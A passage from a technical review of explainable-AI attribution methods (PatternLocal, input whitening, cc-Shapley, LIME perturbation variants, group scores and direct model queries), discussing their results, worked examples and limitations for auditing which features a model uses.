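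Gjølbye and colleagues state that x3 gets zero for any proximity weights that depend only on distance. That seems mistaken, because their proof uses the covariances of the whole dataset, and weighting the examples changes those covariances. The table shows the covariances with ỹ when all three sources have variance 1 and the proximity weights follow a bell curve of width h around the input.

| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
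|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| PatternLocal, all examples weighted equally | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| PatternLocal, h = 3 | −0.69 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| PatternLocal, h = 1 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

In a small round neighbourhood the features vary about equally in every direction, so their correlations disappear and the scores become proportional to the gradient again. A small neighbourhood suits a strongly curved model, but it weakens the correction for correlation.

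Like the activation pattern, PatternLocal can credit a feature the model doesn't use if it is correlated with one the model does use. The local weights from step 1 are a better guide for an auditor who wants to know which features the model uses.

### How PatternLocal performed

On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal did better than all the other methods on the XOR task and when the shapes moved or rotated, except that simple edge detectors did as well or better when moving shapes lay on smoothed noise. Gjølbye and colleagues also ran a test on the XOR task in which they gradually replaced white noise with smoothed noise. The other methods got worse as the correlation increased, while PatternLocal stayed about the same. This is good evidence that the improvement comes from handling suppressors.

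The comparison favored PatternLocal, though. The researchers tuned each method's settings on a separate set of images to bring its maps as close as possible to the known correct answer. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, LIME had one, and several methods had none. Nobody can tune a method this way on real data, where the correct answer is unknown.

The results were weaker on brain scans of healthy adults with three to five artificial lesions added to each image. A network learned to distinguish compact lesions from irregular ones. PatternLocal and LIME scored superpixels, while the other methods scored single pixels. The table gives the earth mover's distance between the scores and the lesions (lower is better) and the share of credit that fell outside the lesions, first for all scores and then only for those above 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1.

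| Method | Distance, all scores | Outside, all scores | Distance, top scores | Outside, top scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 93% | 0.171 | 80% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |

With all scores included, PatternLocal did worse than every method except LIME. It had the smallest distance only when just the top scores were counted, and even then most of its credit fell outside the lesions, partly because some superpixels cross a lesion's border. (Integrated Gradients' 54% varied greatly between images.) The paper's claim that PatternLocal consistently outperformed existing methods on both sets of images is therefore too strong.

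The method also assumes that a feature means the same thing in every example. This is reasonable for brain scans taken from a standard angle, but in holiday photographs the same pixel may show a face in one picture and the sky in another.

### Whitening the inputs

Whitening removes the correlations before training. A linear transformation replaces the features with uncorrelated ones that have variance 1, and the model is trained on these. Infinitely many transformations do this, and some keep each new feature close to an original one, so that a map of the attribution scores still resembles the image.

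In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested four whitening transformations and a related technique, partial regression. They used 8-by-8-pixel XAI-TRIS images with smoothed noise, 16 attribution methods and three types of model (a linear classifier, a fully connected network and a convolutional network).

- Sphering, symmetric orthogonalization and optimal signal preservation, which treat all pixels alike, helped most. Averaged over all tasks and methods, they brought the scores almost to the level for white noise.
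- Cholesky whitening, which goes through the pixels in order and removes what the earlier ones predict, helped less.
- Partial regression, which replaces each pixel with the part that the others can't predict linearly, also helped less.

The gains varied considerably between attribution methods and types of model, and the paper gives no overall figure for them. The transformations remove only linear relationships, which Clark and colleagues think may explain why they were less effective on the non-linear tasks.

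They also applied the transformations to the earlier Gaussian case, in which the suppressor x2 gets a weight about as large as that of x1. With the same values as before, its weight is still 39% as large after sphering, because the second new feature is a mixture, −0.32·x1 + 1.64·x2, and the x1 part carries some of the signal. The new feature is informative and deserves credit, but a reader who sees it displayed in the place of x2 will wrongly conclude that x2 is informative.

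In this case, partial regression gives the suppressor a weight of exactly zero. It replaces x1 with x1 − (c·s1/s2)·x2, which is what the best classifier computes, so the classifier uses no other feature. But the classifier still depends on x2, because the new first feature is calculated from it.

Partial regression removes the suppressor's weight. Cholesky whitening also does so if x2 comes first in the order, because the second new feature is then the same difference, up to scale. Clark and colleagues report that only partial regression removes the weight. Their published Cholesky weights for this order don't show the removal, apparently because they swapped the features without swapping the class means.

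Whitening can't explain a model that is already in use, because it requires training a different one.

### cc-Shapley and other causal Shapley values

In cc-Shapley (causal context Shapley), Martin and Haufe supply causal knowledge as a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. In their breakfast example, diabetes and the carbohydrates in the breakfast each have an arrow to the glucose reading.

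Ordinary Shapley values measure how much a feature improves the guess at the target when some other features, the context, are already known. In cc-Shapley, someone sets the context features instead of observing them:

importance of xj in context S = E[Y | xj, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

Here do(S) means that an outside intervention fixes the features in S, which cuts the arrows leading into them. The final score averages over all orders of the features, as usual.

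Observing a high glucose reading makes breakfast relevant to the diagnosis. But if a technician simply sets the reading to 130, neither breakfast nor diabetes explains it, so knowing the breakfast says nothing about diabetes. Breakfast gets a score of zero. The scores for two patients with a reading of 130 follow from the formula:

| Carbohydrates in the breakfast | Shapley: glucose | Shapley: breakfast | cc-Shapley: glucose | cc-Shapley: breakfast |
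|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 100 | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0 |

The correction for breakfast remains but now counts only towards the glucose score. As a result, the cc-Shapley scores no longer add up to the change in the predicted probability. For the second patient, the ordinary scores add up to the full change of −0.15, while the cc-Shapley scores account for only part of it.

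Unlike a method that considers one feature at a time, cc-Shapley also credits the switches of the staircase lamp, because once someone sets one switch, the position of the other determines whether the lamp is on.

In a second simulated example, a high body mass index raised the risk of diabetes, but ordinary Shapley values made it look like evidence against diabetes once blood sugar was known. cc-Shapley gave it the correct sign. Martin and Haufe also used real measurements of eight proteins with a published causal graph. One protein, PKC, had a slightly positive association with the target protein when considered on its own. Its ordinary Shapley score was mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley score was slightly positive. They expected this result, but there was no independent correct answer to check it against.

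Martin and Haufe compared their method with earlier causal Shapley values on the breakfast example:

- Causal Shapley values, from Tom Heskes and colleagues (2020), measure how interventions on the features change the model's output. They still count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes, because changing the breakfast entry after fixing the glucose reading lowers the output.
- do-Shapley, from Yonghan Jung and colleagues (2022), measures effects on the target itself. It gives both features zero, since neither causes diabetes. This is correct for someone who wants to prevent diabetes but useless for someone who wants to diagnose it.
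- Asymmetric Shapley values, from Christopher Frye and colleagues (2020), use only orders in which causes come before effects. Martin and Haufe adapted them to the target, and they then credited glucose alone. But if diabetes affects one measurement only through another, the more distant measurement gets zero, even though it is informative.

The main difficulty is obtaining the causal graph. Algorithms can sometimes recover it from data when relationships are linear and the noise is non-Gaussian, as Martin and Haufe did in simulations. In most cases, experts have to supply it, and the method also assumes that no confounder is missing. The computation grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features give 5,120 combinations of a feature and a context, and the basic version fits two models for each. The method can't yet be used on images, because a pixel has no fixed meaning that could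 go into a causal graph.

Since cc-Shapley describes the target rather than a particular trained model, it can't tell an auditor what a bank's model uses.

### LIME with more realistic perturbations

A more modest correction changes only LIME's perturbations. *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (2019) confirmed with a statistical test that LIME's perturbed inputs differ significantly from the training data, and suggested using real examples near the input instead.

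The grey patches that LIME usually uses to hide parts of an image can themselves affect the classifier's output. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) ran LIME on 200 photographs and found that the classifier often labelled the perturbed images "jigsaw puzzle" or "maze". A variant called LIME-G largely removed this bias by filling the missing patches with plausible content from a generative model. LIME-G's maps also changed much less when the number of superpixels went from 50 to 150, although this stability doesn't show that the maps are correct.

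Shi, Zhang and Fan (2020), in *A Modified Perturbed Sampling Method for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanation*, represent the superpixels as a network and draw sets of superpixels that are all connected to each other. They report that the resulting explanations imitate the model better and are easier to understand. *Explainable AI for Radar Resource Management* (2025) notes that this approach works only for images and proposes a deep learning variant for correlated radar measurements.

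*Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Cinquini and Guidotti, 2022) presents CALIME, a method for tables that first estimates a causal graph from the data. It then randomly changes the features that have no causes in the graph and computes the others from their causes. In the paper's loan example, education depends on age, so a perturbed customer's education can change only if their age does. Cinquini and Guidotti tested CALIME on five tables and report that it imitated the models better than LIME and gave more stable explanations.

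But realistic perturbations can bring back credit for features that the model ignores, as the earlier ridge example showed, and CALIME creates especially strong correlations. Suppose that a model's output equals age and doesn't depend on education at all. Measure both from their averages, and let education be exactly 1.25 times age in every perturbed row. Two surrogates then imitate the model perfectly:

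g = 1 · age

g = 0.8 · education

CALIME fits its surrogate with Lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the weights. Lasso therefore selects the second surrogate, which has the smaller weight and gives all the credit to the ignored feature. Rescaling the columns to the same spread would only make the two surrogates' penalties equal.

Cinquini and Guidotti evaluated how well the surrogate imitated the model, how plausible the perturbations were and how stable the explanations were. None of these measures would reveal the error, because both surrogates make identical predictions on every plausible row. Only an implausible row, where age changes but education stays the same, could show which feature the model uses.

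### One score for a group

If the data can't separate the effects of two features, the user may not need a score for each. In the earlier drug example, changing weight alone gave a different answer for each of the three formulas. Changing height and weight together, from 200 cm and 100 kg to 150 cm and 50 kg, lowers the dose from 100 to 50 under all three. The new combination is also realistic, so the test stays within the range of the training data.

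LIME can score a group of columns by switching them all on or off together, and a Shapley calculation can do so by treating the group as a single input. The group's score can differ from the sum of its members' separate scores. Suppose a model outputs 1 if three independent fair coins all come up heads, and 0 otherwise. When all three are heads, each coin has an interventional Shapley value of 0.292, so the first two coins' values sum to 0.583. If those two coins are grouped, the group gets 0.563 and the third coin's value rises to 0.313.

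Someone also has to choose the groups. The same length in centimetres and millimetres belongs in one group, but in economic data most features may be weakly correlated with many others, leaving no clear boundaries between groups. A group score also doesn't show whether the model uses a particular feature in the group. If a lender groups income with postcode, a regulator can't tell from the score whether the model uses the postcode.

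### Direct queries

A regulator with access to the model can change the postcode and see whether the output changes, the approach Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Testing whether a single named change matters takes only two evaluations of the model, one before the change and one after.

Checking a whole range of values takes more queries, but for one feature not many. Suppose that the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, and that somewhere in a range of width δ it differs from its original value by at least ε. Because the slope is limited, the output must differ from that value over a stretch at least ε/L wide. A random query lands there with a probability of at least ε/(L·δ), so n queries detect the dependence with a probability of at least

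1 − (1 − ε/(L·δ))ⁿ

(Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula with 2ε, which applies if the largest difference lies well inside the range.) With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and a difference of 0.01, eleven queries give a probability above 90%. Testing several features jointly, such as the pixels of a watermark, takes many more queries.

Direct queries need no data, but correlation still matters because the user has to decide what happens to the other features. In the breakfast example, changing the carbohydrate entry from 20 to 100 units while keeping the glucose reading at 130 lowers the predicted probability of diabetes from almost 1 to almost 0. If the patient had really eaten the larger breakfast, the reading would have been 32 points higher and the prediction would not have changed. Changing only the entry shows the effect of a typing error. To see the effect of a different breakfast, the user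 has to know that food raises glucose and change the reading too.

An engineer also has to suspect a feature before testing it, and attribution maps can help identify features to suspect, as they did for DeGrave and colleagues.
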